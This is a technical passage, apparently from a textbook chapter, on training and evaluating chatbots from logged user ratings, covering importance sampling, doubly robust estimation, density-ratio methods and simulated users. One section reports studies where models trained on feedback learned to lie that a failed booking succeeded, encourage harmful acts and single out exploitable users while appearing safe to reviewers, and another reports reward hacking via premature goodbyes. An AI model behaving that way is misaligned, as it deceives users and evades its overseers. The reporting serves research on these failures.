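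where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ when the policy chooses the action itself. Suppose that asking a customer for the order number is worth 3.75 under either of two bots. If the old bot averages 3 in that situation, the question earns +0.75. If its successor averages 4.5, the same question earns −0.75. A learner that treats both numbers as fixed rewards will average them to zero and conclude that the question makes no difference.

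Feedback that depends on the current policy is useful in live training, because people are judging the policy that the algorithm is about to change. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to a local optimum with it. An offline learner gets feedback on a policy that may have been out of service for a year, and customers who rated the bot when it was poor will have praised mediocre replies. If the shop records which policy was running, it can standardise ratings within each policy, but this gives every policy the same average and so hides which was better. It is uncertain how strongly this effect applies to customers. The workers knew they were trainers and had watched the dog's earlier attempts, whereas only regular customers have seen the bot's earlier replies.

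### Approval and benefit

A rating records approval at one moment, and people sometimes approve of things that harm them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Since several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the new reward.

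*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect in simulation, with language models playing the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the model thumbs up or down, and the researchers retrained it on the results. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. Admitting the error brought bad ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a poor idea. In another scenario, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or use violence, and the model learned to give it.

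The most worrying result is that when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the bot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everybody else. A developer reading a random sample of transcripts would rarely see anything wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration either. Mixing safety data into training improved test scores without removing much of the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

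These experiments show what happens when a model learns from exploitable feedback, but not how many real users give such feedback. The researchers created the vulnerable users by asking a language model to invent gullible people who depended on the chatbot. The booking scenario is more convincing because the user doesn't have to be gullible, only unable to see what the bot did, as every customer of the shop is. This failure is also easier to prevent, by taking the reward from the booking record.

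In these simulations, each retrained bot was tested on users. A fixed batch prevents that, but a reward model trained on the batch can still learn that a trick earns high ratings, and a policy trained against that reward model will then use the trick.

### Training on the reactions of deployed users

At Meta, Han and colleagues chose Love reactions as their reward partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. People who like the chatbot may do both, so this doesn't show that replies that earn Love reactions bring users back. The researchers trained a reward model on the million examples and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the Love reward weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million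 prompts for each.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned that people often give a heart when they say goodbye. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished, and both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The tone became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores and couldn't reliably distinguish true answers from false ones.

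The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts to 128 in every 100,000 replies. The remaining users didn't indicate whether they preferred the new tone. For the smaller increase, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, but this calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. The reward model was more useful for forecasting. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live reaction rate.

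Correcting a reply provides more information than clicking a heart. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained a code-completion model to suggest the code that programmers had left in their files after the system suggested a completion. With 50,000 such examples and five months of adjustments, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Acceptance can rise because a system makes fewer suggestions, and part of the training data did teach the model when to make no suggestion. But the share of all code that the model wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so fewer suggestions can't be the whole explanation. These internal figures compare successive months, without random assignment. The code a programmer leaves may also be a quick fix, which the model then learns as the right answer.

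In conversation the correction usually comes as another message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn it into a reward for each token of the reply. They show the model the conversation $x$ twice, once as it was and once with the user's next message $o$ added, and compare the probabilities of each token $y_i$ given the tokens before it:

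$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the model gives the extra words a lower probability when its input includes the complaint. A word whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 gets a value of $\log(0.1/0.4) \approx -1.39$, and training makes it rarer. When the next message is about something else, the values stay close to zero. This addresses the problem of assigning credit to individual words without any rating, but it requires a user who replies. Of about 20,000 conversations in the dataset, about 6,000 ended after the first answer, so the method could not use them.

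The other 14,000 came from people talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The logs don't contain those models' token probabilities, so Kleine Buening and colleagues could not compute importance weights and accepted a biased objective. Training still raised scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers, from 49.3 to 51.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 37.9 to 46.1 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Imitating the logged replies instead cut the smaller model's score to 18.9, so the gain came from the users' messages. However, the smaller model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The method also cannot tell a fair complaint from an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules.

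Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, explain why such filtering is hard. When a user's complaint conflicts with the model's existing knowledge, the user may have information the model lacks or may be wrong, and the model is poorly equipped to tell which. They had a language model rewrite replies according to users' complaints, then trained two models on the rewritten replies using standard methods. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the trained model scored below the original model.

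Their own system first has the model predict what users would ask for. If the prediction is close to the real complaints, the system trains an add-on that answers directly. If the two are far apart, or the trained add-on fails a check, it trains a critic that suggests changes to a draft, so that learning something wrong does less harm. In a benchmark with simulated users, the system beat the original model on all four types of task, for example by 77.1 to 74.4 on short questions with long answers. It also beat the alternatives on logs from real people, but a reward model picked the winners.

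## Estimating how users would rate a new policy from old records

Once every recorded conversation has a reward, the shop can estimate a new bot's average rating, $J(\pi)$, before any customer talks to it. But the recorded ratings come from conversations with the logging policy, $\pi_0$. An estimator can reweight those ratings, predict the new bot's ratings, or combine the two approaches.

### Reweighting the recorded ratings

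In the batch of ten conversations, the eight A's averaged 3 and the two B's earned 5 and 4, but the new policy would send B to 80% of customers instead of 20%. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each rating $R_i$ by its importance weight $w_i$, 0.25 for A and 4 for B:

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i = \frac{0.25 \times 24 + 4 \times 9}{10} = 4.2$$

The formula is right on average because the logging policy's probabilities cancel. The logging policy sends B to 20% of customers, and the formula counts each of them four times. This gives $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, the share of customers who would get B from the new policy. The result holds whatever the ratings depend on, as long as the logging policy sometimes gives every reply that the new policy would.

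For a conversation with several replies, the weight is the probability of the whole conversation under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$w = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_0}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The customers' contributions, $d_0$ and $T$, appear in both probabilities and cancel. The shop therefore needs no model of how customers behave, which is the method's main advantage.

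An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a single batch. Suppose another ten conversations contain nine A replies with a mean rating of 3 and one B reply rated 5. The estimate is then 2.68, lower than the average rating of either reply. With seven A's and three B's at their usual averages, the estimate is 5.93, above the scale's maximum of 5. The weights should add up to ten, but they add up to 6.25 in the first case and 13.75 in the second.

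Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat J_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The two estimates become 4.28 and 4.31, and the result always stays within the range of the recorded ratings. The formula introduces some bias, which disappears as the batch grows. About 11% of ten-conversation batches contain no B, and for these the formula returns A's average, 3.

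The spread of the weights shows how much information remains after reweighting. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10^2}{8 \times 0.0625 + 2 \times 16} \approx 3.1$$

so the ten recorded ratings are worth about three ratings from people who had talked to the new bot. This figure can mislead badly. In a batch of ten A's all the weights are equal, and the effective sample size is a perfect ten, though nobody rated the reply that the new bot would usually send. The average weight does give a warning, because it should be close to 1 and is only 0.25.

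### The cost of length

The variance of an importance-sampling estimate depends on the mean squared weight, which for one reply is $0.8 \times 0.25^2 + 0.2 \times 4^2 = 3.25$. If the bot makes a similar choice at every turn, the mean squares multiply, reaching $3.25^{10} \approx 131{,}000$ over ten turns. The shop would then need roughly 131,000 recorded conversations to learn as much as it would from one conversation with the new bot.

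About 68% of the new bot's ten-turn conversations would contain eight or more B's, but only about one in 13,000 recorded conversations does. A batch of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the plain estimate will then be far too low. If one does appear, its weight will be at least 4,096 and the estimate will be far too high. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave this problem its usual name, the curse of horizon. The paper notes that self-normalising reduces the variance but does not stop it growing exponentially.

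The problem is worse when each token counts as an action. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a language model's token probabilities before and after one round of feedback on competition mathematics problems. The average log ratio per token was 0.129, a factor of about 1.14. Over 100 tokens, that factor compounds to about 390,000, and the researchers judged weights for whole answers infeasible.

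One way to keep the weights small is to average the log ratios over the length of the text. According to *VESPO* (2026), this introduces a bias that depends on length, because a short answer and a long one with the same ratio per token get the same weight even though their true weights are very different. Another way is to weight each token by its own ratio alone. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that this corrects the choice of token to follow the new policy but doesn't correct for the text before it, which still comes from the old one.

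Per-step importance sampling saves some variance without adding bias. A reply can't change a reward that came before it, so each reward needs only the ratios up to that point:

$$\hat J_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\rho_k^{(i)}\right) r_t^{(i)}$$

The omitted ratios average 1, so leaving them out does no harm. The weight on a thumbs-up for the second reply would have a mean square of about 10.6 instead of 131,000. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes a self-normalised version as the most practical member of the family.

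Most of the shop's conversations have only one rating, at the end. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, point out that when the whole rating falls on the last step, the per-step formula is identical to the plain one. They train a network to split each rating into rewards for single steps. The rewards must add up to the rating after discounting, and similar steps should get similar rewards. This restores the advantage of per-step weights, but the network uses the later steps of a conversation as well as the earlier ones. A reconstructed reward can therefore depend on replies that came after it, in which case omitting the later ratios is no longer exactly correct.

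A developer can sometimes shrink the weights by ignoring the order in which a model lists its responses. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses records in which people ranked several responses to a prompt, and estimates how often another model's first response would be the person's favourite. Plain weights compare the chances that the two models produce the same list in the same order. If people's preferences don't depend on the order of the list, the weights can instead compare the chances of producing the same set. Seven responses can be listed in 5,040 orders, all of which form the same set. When people have ranked every possible response, both models always produce the same set, so all the weights are 1. Nobody can list every possible response from a real language model, so the researchers suggest working with the most frequent ones.

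### Predicting the ratings

The direct method avoids weights. It fits a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ to the recorded ratings, then averages its predictions over the replies that the new policy would give in each recorded situation:

$$\hat J_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a)$$

If the model predicts each reply's average, the result is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4.5 = 4.2$, as before. In practice every situation differs, and the model has to generalise from those in the records.

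The estimate is right if the model's predictions are right for the new policy's replies, but those predictions are the least reliable. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) observe in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the model is fitted without knowledge of the new policy. With eight A's for every two B's, it can reach a low overall error by predicting A well and B badly. Suppose it predicts 3 for A and 3.5 for B. The estimate falls to 3.4, and more data won't help if the model is too simple to fit both replies. The result doesn't reveal the problem, because predictions vary little from batch to batch even when they are wrong. Jiang and Li consider this kind of bias so hard to measure that it undermines trust in the whole approach.

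In longer conversations, final ratings also reflect the old bot's later choices, which fitted Q-evaluation replaces with the new bot's. Starting from any guess $Q_0$, the method repeatedly fits a model to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big[ Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a') \Big]^2$$

The sum is over all recorded transitions. The first round estimates the value of final replies, the second estimates the value of the replies before them, and so on back to the opening message. The estimate of $J(\pi)$ is then the average value of the new policy's first replies.

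Suppose the old bot asks for an order number. Three customers in ten leave and give a 2. When the others supply the number, the bot sends a tracking link 90% of the time, for a mean rating of 4, and offers a refund 10% of the time, for a mean of 5. A model fitted to the final ratings would estimate the value of asking the question as $0.7 \times (0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 5) + 0.3 \times 2 = 3.47$. The new bot would always offer the refund, so fitted Q-evaluation gives $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.1$. This method avoids multiplying importance weights, but its estimate depends on the few customers who were offered a refund. If there were none, the model would still assign the refund a value, and each round of fitting would carry that unsupported value back to earlier replies. Gao and colleagues add that a single reward at the end makes value functions hard to learn from a small batch.

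### Using the ratings to correct the predictions

Doubly robust estimation starts with the direct method and uses the weights only to correct its errors. For a single reply the formula is:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \hat J_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(R_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

The model that predicts 3 for A and 3.5 for B is right on average about the A's, but the two B's earned 1.5 and 0.5 more than it predicted. Weighting these errors by 4 and dividing by ten adds 0.8 to the direct estimate of 3.4, which brings it back to 4.2. In the unlucky batch with only one B, rated 5, the result is 4.0, compared with 2.68 from plain weighting. The weights are just as large, but they multiply prediction errors, which are smaller than the ratings.

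Dudík and colleagues work out exactly what happens when both ingredients are wrong. Let $\Delta$ be the error of the reward model and let $\delta = 1 - p/\hat p$, where $p$ is the true logging probability of the reply and $\hat p$ the one used in the formula. For a policy that always picks one reply in each situation, the biases have these sizes:

$$|\mathbb{E}[\Delta]| \ \text{(direct)}, \qquad |\mathbb{E}[r\,\delta]| \ \text{(weighting)}, \qquad |\mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\delta]| \ \text{(doubly robust)}$$

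For example, suppose a policy that always sends B has a true value of 4.5. The model's prediction is 1 too low, and the log records B's probability as 0.25 when it was really 0.2, so $\delta = 0.2$. The direct method is then off by 1, weighting is off by 0.9, and doubly robust estimation is off by only 0.2, the product of the model's error and $\delta$. The method is called doubly robust because this product is small whenever either error is small. If both are large, it offers no protection.

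Jiang and Li extend the formula to whole conversations by working backwards from the last reply. At each step,

$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t,a) + \rho_t\Big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

with $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$, and the average of $\hat V_0$ over all conversations is the estimate. They tested it on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill within 100 steps. It was more accurate than importance sampling in all four versions of the test, and even a constant guess in place of $\hat Q$ helped most of the time.

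Even a perfect $\hat Q$ would not remove all the variance. It removes the variance from the old bot's random choice of reply, but not the variance from how the customer reacted, which the weights still magnify. This matters more for conversations than for Mountain Car, where the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

The weighted correction is unbiased only if its conversations were not used to fit $\hat r$ or $\hat Q$ or to train the new policy. The estimate will be too high for a bot trained to do well on those same conversations, so the shop has to set some records aside before training begins. To waste fewer of these records, Jiang and Li split them into parts, correct each part with a model fitted to the others, and average the results.

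### Weighting situations instead of conversations

Liu and colleagues avoid the long product by using the ratio of how often the two policies reach each situation, rather than how likely they are to produce the whole sequence that led there.

In their example, the situations form a circle. The old policy usually moves clockwise and the new one anticlockwise, each with the same probability, say 0.8. The weight of a long path is a product of 4's and 0.25's and soon gets out of hand. Yet both policies visit every point on the circle equally often, so a reward earned there needs only the ratio for the latest move. Its mean square stays at 3.25 however long the path is. In general,

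$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\; r(s,a)\right]$$

where $J_{\text{avg}}$ is the average reward per step and $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$.

Nobody knows the ratio $w(s) = d_\pi(s)/d_{\pi_0}(s)$ in advance, but it has to satisfy a balance condition. Under any policy, the flow into a situation must match the time spent there. Among the recorded transitions that lead to a given $s'$, the quantity $w(s)\rho(a \mid s) - w(s')$ must therefore average zero. Most situations occur only once in the data, so Liu and colleagues can't check this one situation at a time. They train a second function $f$ to find patterns in the violations, and adjust $w$ until

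$$L(w,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(w(s)\,\rho(a \mid s) - w(s')\big) f(s')\big]$$

is close to zero for every $f$ in a large class.

Their method requires a single, known logging policy. *DualDICE* (2019) removes this requirement. (DICE stands for "distribution correction estimation".) It looks for the function $\nu$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{batch}}\big[(\nu - \mathcal{B}^\pi\nu)(s,a)^2\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

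where $\mathcal{B}^\pi\nu(s,a)$ is the discounted average of $\nu$ at the next situation and the new policy's next action. At the minimum, the difference $\nu - \mathcal{B}^\pi\nu$ equals the ratio $\zeta(s,a)$ between how often the new policy and the batch produce that situation and action. The logging policy's probabilities appear nowhere in the formula. The derivation works only with a discount factor below 1, a restriction that *GenDICE* (2020) lifts.

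Jiang, Dai and colleagues adapted the approach to rated conversations of different lengths. They pad every conversation with dummy steps to a common length $T_{\max}$ and join the end of one to the start of the next, which turns the batch into one endless interaction. The estimate is the average rating weighted by $\zeta$, multiplied by $T_{\max}$ because only one step in $T_{\max}$ has a rating. They divide by the sum of the $\zeta$'s, as in self-normalised sampling, because the estimates could otherwise diverge.

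The theory looks promising for long interactions. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) considers problems with a finite number of situations. Earlier work had bounded the mean squared error by a multiple of $H^3/n$, where $H$ is here the number of steps, so the bound grows quickly with length but not exponentially. The paper's estimator reduces the error to the best achievable rate, $H^2/n$, in large batches. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that long interactions allow accurate estimates only for policies close to the logging policy, unless the rules of the process stay the same from step to step, in which case very different policies can be evaluated too.

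Conversations fit these results poorly. A long history almost never recurs, and only one path leads to it, so its ratio is exactly the product of weights that the method was supposed to avoid. The method can improve on that product only by treating different histories as equivalent, which Jiang, Dai and colleagues leave to a pre-trained language model. If the model treats a patient customer and an exasperated one as the same, the mistake carries over into the estimate. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) gives some protection by combining the ratio with a value function, so that only one of them has to be accurate.

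### Talking to a simulated user

The shop could also have the new bot talk to a simulated customer, either a model trained on the recorded messages or a general language model with instructions to play the part. The estimate is the average predicted rating over $m$ simulated conversations $\hat\tau_j$:

$$\hat J_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat R(\hat\tau_j)$$

The simulation estimate is correct if simulated customers behave and rate like real ones. It uses no weights, and the number of simulated conversations, $m$, can be as large as the computing budget allows. But errors accumulate, because one unrealistic message leads the conversation somewhere no real customer would have taken it.

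Language models that simulate customers are easier to serve than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on customer-service tasks, and found that the models supplied all the details at once, seldom pushed back and inflated the bot's success rate. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations, its scores were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 stars on a scale from 1 to 5. Simulated customers' cooperation can also change how bots rank, because it mostly helps bots that cope badly with difficult customers. A bot's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), replacing one simulating model with another moved the same bot's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

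### How accurate any estimate can be

Reply C is missing from the log. Suppose a third bot would send B to half the customers and C to the other half. The weights are 0 for A and 2.5 for B, so plain importance sampling gives 2.25, as if everyone who got C had rated it zero. Self-normalising gives 4.5, as if C were as good as B. Neither estimate uses any information about C, and a rating from a reward model or a simulated customer would only be a guess.

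No estimator can do better from these records, because the batch would look the same whether customers would rate C 1 or 5. If B's mean really is 4.5, the third bot's true value could be anywhere from 2.75 to 4.75, so every method will be wrong by at least one star in one of the two cases.

When a reply is rare but not absent, the limit depends on the weights. Jiang and Li derive it for the case in which the situation is the full history and a single reward comes at the end. The variance of any unbiased estimator is at least

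$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[V(s_0)] + \sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}\Big[\rho_{0:t}^2\;\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big)\Big]\right)$$

where $\rho_{0:t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$, $V$ is the value of a situation under the new policy, and $V(s_{H+1})$ stands for the final rating. Each term is the uncertainty in how the customer will react, multiplied by the squared weight at that point. For ten-turn conversations with a mean squared weight of 131,000, suppose ratings of identical conversations have a standard deviation of 1. The last term alone then requires about 13 million recorded conversations for a standard error of 0.1. With the new bot in service, the same source of error would require 100.

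Doubly robust estimation with a perfect $\hat Q$ reaches this limit. Biased methods can get below it, though not always usefully: an estimator that answers 3.5 whatever the data has no variance at all. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, therefore bound the total error, bias included, of every possible estimator for single replies. When situations hardly ever repeat and the batch is large enough, the mean squared error in the worst case is at least

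$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\rho^2\sigma^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\rho^2 R_{\max}^2]}{700\,n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible average rating. The 700 makes the bound too loose for planning a sample size. What matters is that the squared weights remain, whatever the method. Importance sampling and doubly robust estimation both match the bound up to a constant, so a better method has to assume something more, such as a reward model that is accurate or histories that are interchangeable. The records alone can't confirm such an assumption where they are thin.

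### When the logging probabilities are missing

If nobody recorded the logging probabilities, the shop can estimate them by training a classifier to predict which reply the old bot gave. Estimation errors are most dangerous when they produce a very small probability. Suppose the new policy always sends a reply whose true logging probability is 0.2, so the correct weight is 5. Overestimating the probability by 0.16 gives 0.36 and a weight of 2.8, while underestimating it by the same amount gives 0.04 and a weight of 25.

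Estimated probabilities can still work better than the true ones. In the batch with nine A's and one B, the old bot sent B 10% of the time, though its true probability was 20%. Using the observed shares changes the weights to 0.22 and 8, and plain importance sampling gives 4.6 instead of 2.68. If the new policy's true value is 4.2, the error shrinks from 1.5 to 0.4. The observed shares correct for the batch having too few B's. The remaining error comes from relying on a single customer's rating of B, which happened to be a 5.

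Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) prove in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* that, in large batches, importance sampling has lower variance with estimated logging probabilities than with the true ones. Letting the estimates depend on more of the history lowers the variance further, but it adds bias in small batches and increases the variance of density-ratio methods. The proof assumes that the classifier used to estimate the probabilities can represent the true logging policy. The method can't correct for influences missing from the log, such as the shouting customers who led a supervisor to switch replies.

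Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had to estimate almost everything. Seven students rated 280 of 350 replies from a health-coaching bot. The researchers reduced each reply to two choices, which tool to use and whether to be concise or detailed, which left few enough actions to model. They then estimated satisfaction with

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\hat q(x_t,\pi) + \frac{m_t}{\hat p_t}\,w_t\big(r_t - \hat q(x_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

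This is the doubly robust formula with a correction for missing ratings. $N$ is the number of replies, $x_t$ describes the situation and the user, $\hat q$ is the predicted rating, $m_t$ is 1 if the user rated the reply and 0 if not, and $\hat p_t$ is the estimated probability of a rating. The classifier for tools was off by about 16 percentage points on average, enough to distort the weights considerably. The formula also treats each reply as a separate decision, so it ignores any effect on the rest of the conversation. Ozolcer and Bae don't claim that it accounts for such effects.

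### Clipping the weights

Ozolcer and Bae replaced every weight above 50 with 50. This clipping limits how much one conversation can count, but it biases the estimate. If the shop clips at 2, B's weight falls from 4 to 2 and the mean squared weight falls from 3.25 to 0.85. The expected estimate also falls, from 4.2 to 2.4, and more data would not correct this. Self-normalising the clipped weights gives 4.0 for the original ten conversations. The remaining bias pulls the estimate towards the old bot's average of 3.3, so clipping tends to understate the difference between the new policy and the old one, whether the new policy is better or worse.

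A gentler variant raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for training reward models. A power of 0.5 turns weights of 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2, which gives a self-normalised estimate of 3.75. A power of 0 makes every weight 1, so the estimate is 3.3 whatever the new policy is.

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík use the reward model for any reply whose weight exceeds a threshold, and weighting for the rest. They choose the threshold that minimizes the sum of the estimated variance and the largest squared bias the rating scale allows, so the method accepts bias only where the variance would be worse. Combined with doubly robust estimation, the method did better than the alternatives in tests on ten public classification datasets recast as decisions with partial feedback.

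### Assumptions and failures

All the methods below, except simulation with a general language model, rely on the batch for evidence about the new policy's replies, and none can create evidence about a reply like C.

| Method | What has to hold | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Correct logging probabilities, and some chance of every reply the new policy would give | A few conversations decide the result, and variance grows exponentially with length |
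| Per-step weights | The same, with rewards before the last step | No gain when the only rating comes at the end |
| Self-normalised weights | The same as importance sampling, and a batch large enough for the bias to fade | Returns the average of whatever replies are present when the important ones are missing |
| Clipped weights | Little of the new policy's value comes from replies with large weights | Permanent bias, usually towards the old policy's average after self-normalising |
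| Direct method | A reward model that is accurate for the new policy's replies | A stable estimate that is wrong, with no warning |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Accurate values for the new policy's replies at every step | Guesses about rare replies spread back to earlier ones |
| Doubly robust estimation | Either accurate predictions or correct probabilities, and separate data for fitting and evaluation | Large weights still magnify the randomness of customers, and two bad ingredients give a bad estimate |
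| Density ratios (DICE) | Situations that recur, or a sound way of treating different histories as equivalent | For full histories the ratio becomes the long product again, and bad grouping adds bias |
| Simulated users | Simulated people who behave and rate like real ones | Cooperative users and generous ratings, with errors that build up over the conversation |

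## How well these estimates have matched real human ratings

To check one of these estimates directly, researchers let people use the new policy and compare their average rating with the predicted one. They rarely do this, because it requires the trial that the estimate was meant to replace. An easier check uses several policies that people have already rated. Researchers hide one policy's ratings, estimate its average rating from the records of the others, and repeat this for each policy.

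### Flight bookings and small talk

Jiang, Dai and colleagues ran this check on ENIGMA, their method that pads rated conversations to a common length before estimating density ratios. Padding is necessary because density ratios give the average reward per step, which depends on conversation length. Suppose users rate 20% of a bot's conversations 0 and 80% 1, so the true average is 0.8. If the bad conversations take 10 steps and the good ones 5, the reward per step is $0.8/(0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5) \approx 0.13$. If the lengths are reversed, it is about 0.09, even though the ratings are the same. Padding every conversation to 10 steps gives 0.08 in both cases, and multiplying by 10 recovers 0.8.

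Dividing by the sum of the estimated ratios was also necessary, because training only makes their average approximately 1. In a trial on two of the bots, estimates without this division never approached the true scores. A method that instead fitted Q-values gave estimates that stayed at zero, which the researchers attribute to the single reward at the end.

The first test used 24 bots that sold airline tickets. Twenty doctoral students held five conversations with each bot, 2,400 in all, and every conversation received scores between 0 and 1 for how well the bot had completed the task. These scores reflect whether the booking succeeded more than how satisfied the student was. The students were given prepared messages and told to keep a similar tone, so they varied less than real customers would.

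ENIGMA's estimated scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with the actual scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The main alternative, self-play, in which each bot talked to a simulated customer, had a correlation of 0.73. Much of self-play's correlation came from identifying the very bad bots. Among bots with reasonably good scores, it fell to 0.37, while ENIGMA's was 0.89. These results date from 2021, and language models now imitate customers far more fluently, though Zhou, Sun and colleagues found them still too cooperative.

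The second test comes closer to ordinary ratings. It used 29 small-talk bots that people had rated on ten scales, such as fluency, interest and avoiding repetition. The paper reports 3,316 rated conversations in one place and 2,616 in another. The table shows averages over the ten scales. Rank correlation compares only the order of the bots.

| Method and records | Correlation | Rank correlation |
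|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA, all records of the other bots | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ENIGMA, half of them | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| ENIGMA, 10% of them | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| ENIGMA, without near-identical conversations | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Self-play, all records | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Self-play, without near-identical conversations | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The figure of 0.97 is due in large part to similarity among the bots. Some differed only slightly in how they picked words, so a bot whose ratings were hidden could have a near-copy among the others. The researchers therefore removed every conversation in which the tested bot would have given almost the same reply as the recorded bot at every turn. On the remaining conversations, ENIGMA ranked the bots no better than BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares a bot's replies with human ones and uses no ratings.

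With 10% of the records, the correlation with human ratings varied widely depending on the quality being rated. It was 0.93 for avoiding repetition but only 0.45 for whether users could guess the personality the bot was supposed to have. The average correlation over the ten qualities is therefore not a reliable guide to any one of them.

A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate. If every estimate were exactly one star too high, the correlation would still be 1. This wouldn't affect a choice among new bots, but a shop that compared a new bot's estimate with its current bot's actual rating would overrate the new bot.

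### Final ratings spread over the steps

Gao and colleagues tested whether estimates improve when a network first splits each final outcome into rewards for single steps. For a session $i$ with human return $G_i$, the network chooses the step rewards $\hat r_t$ that maximise

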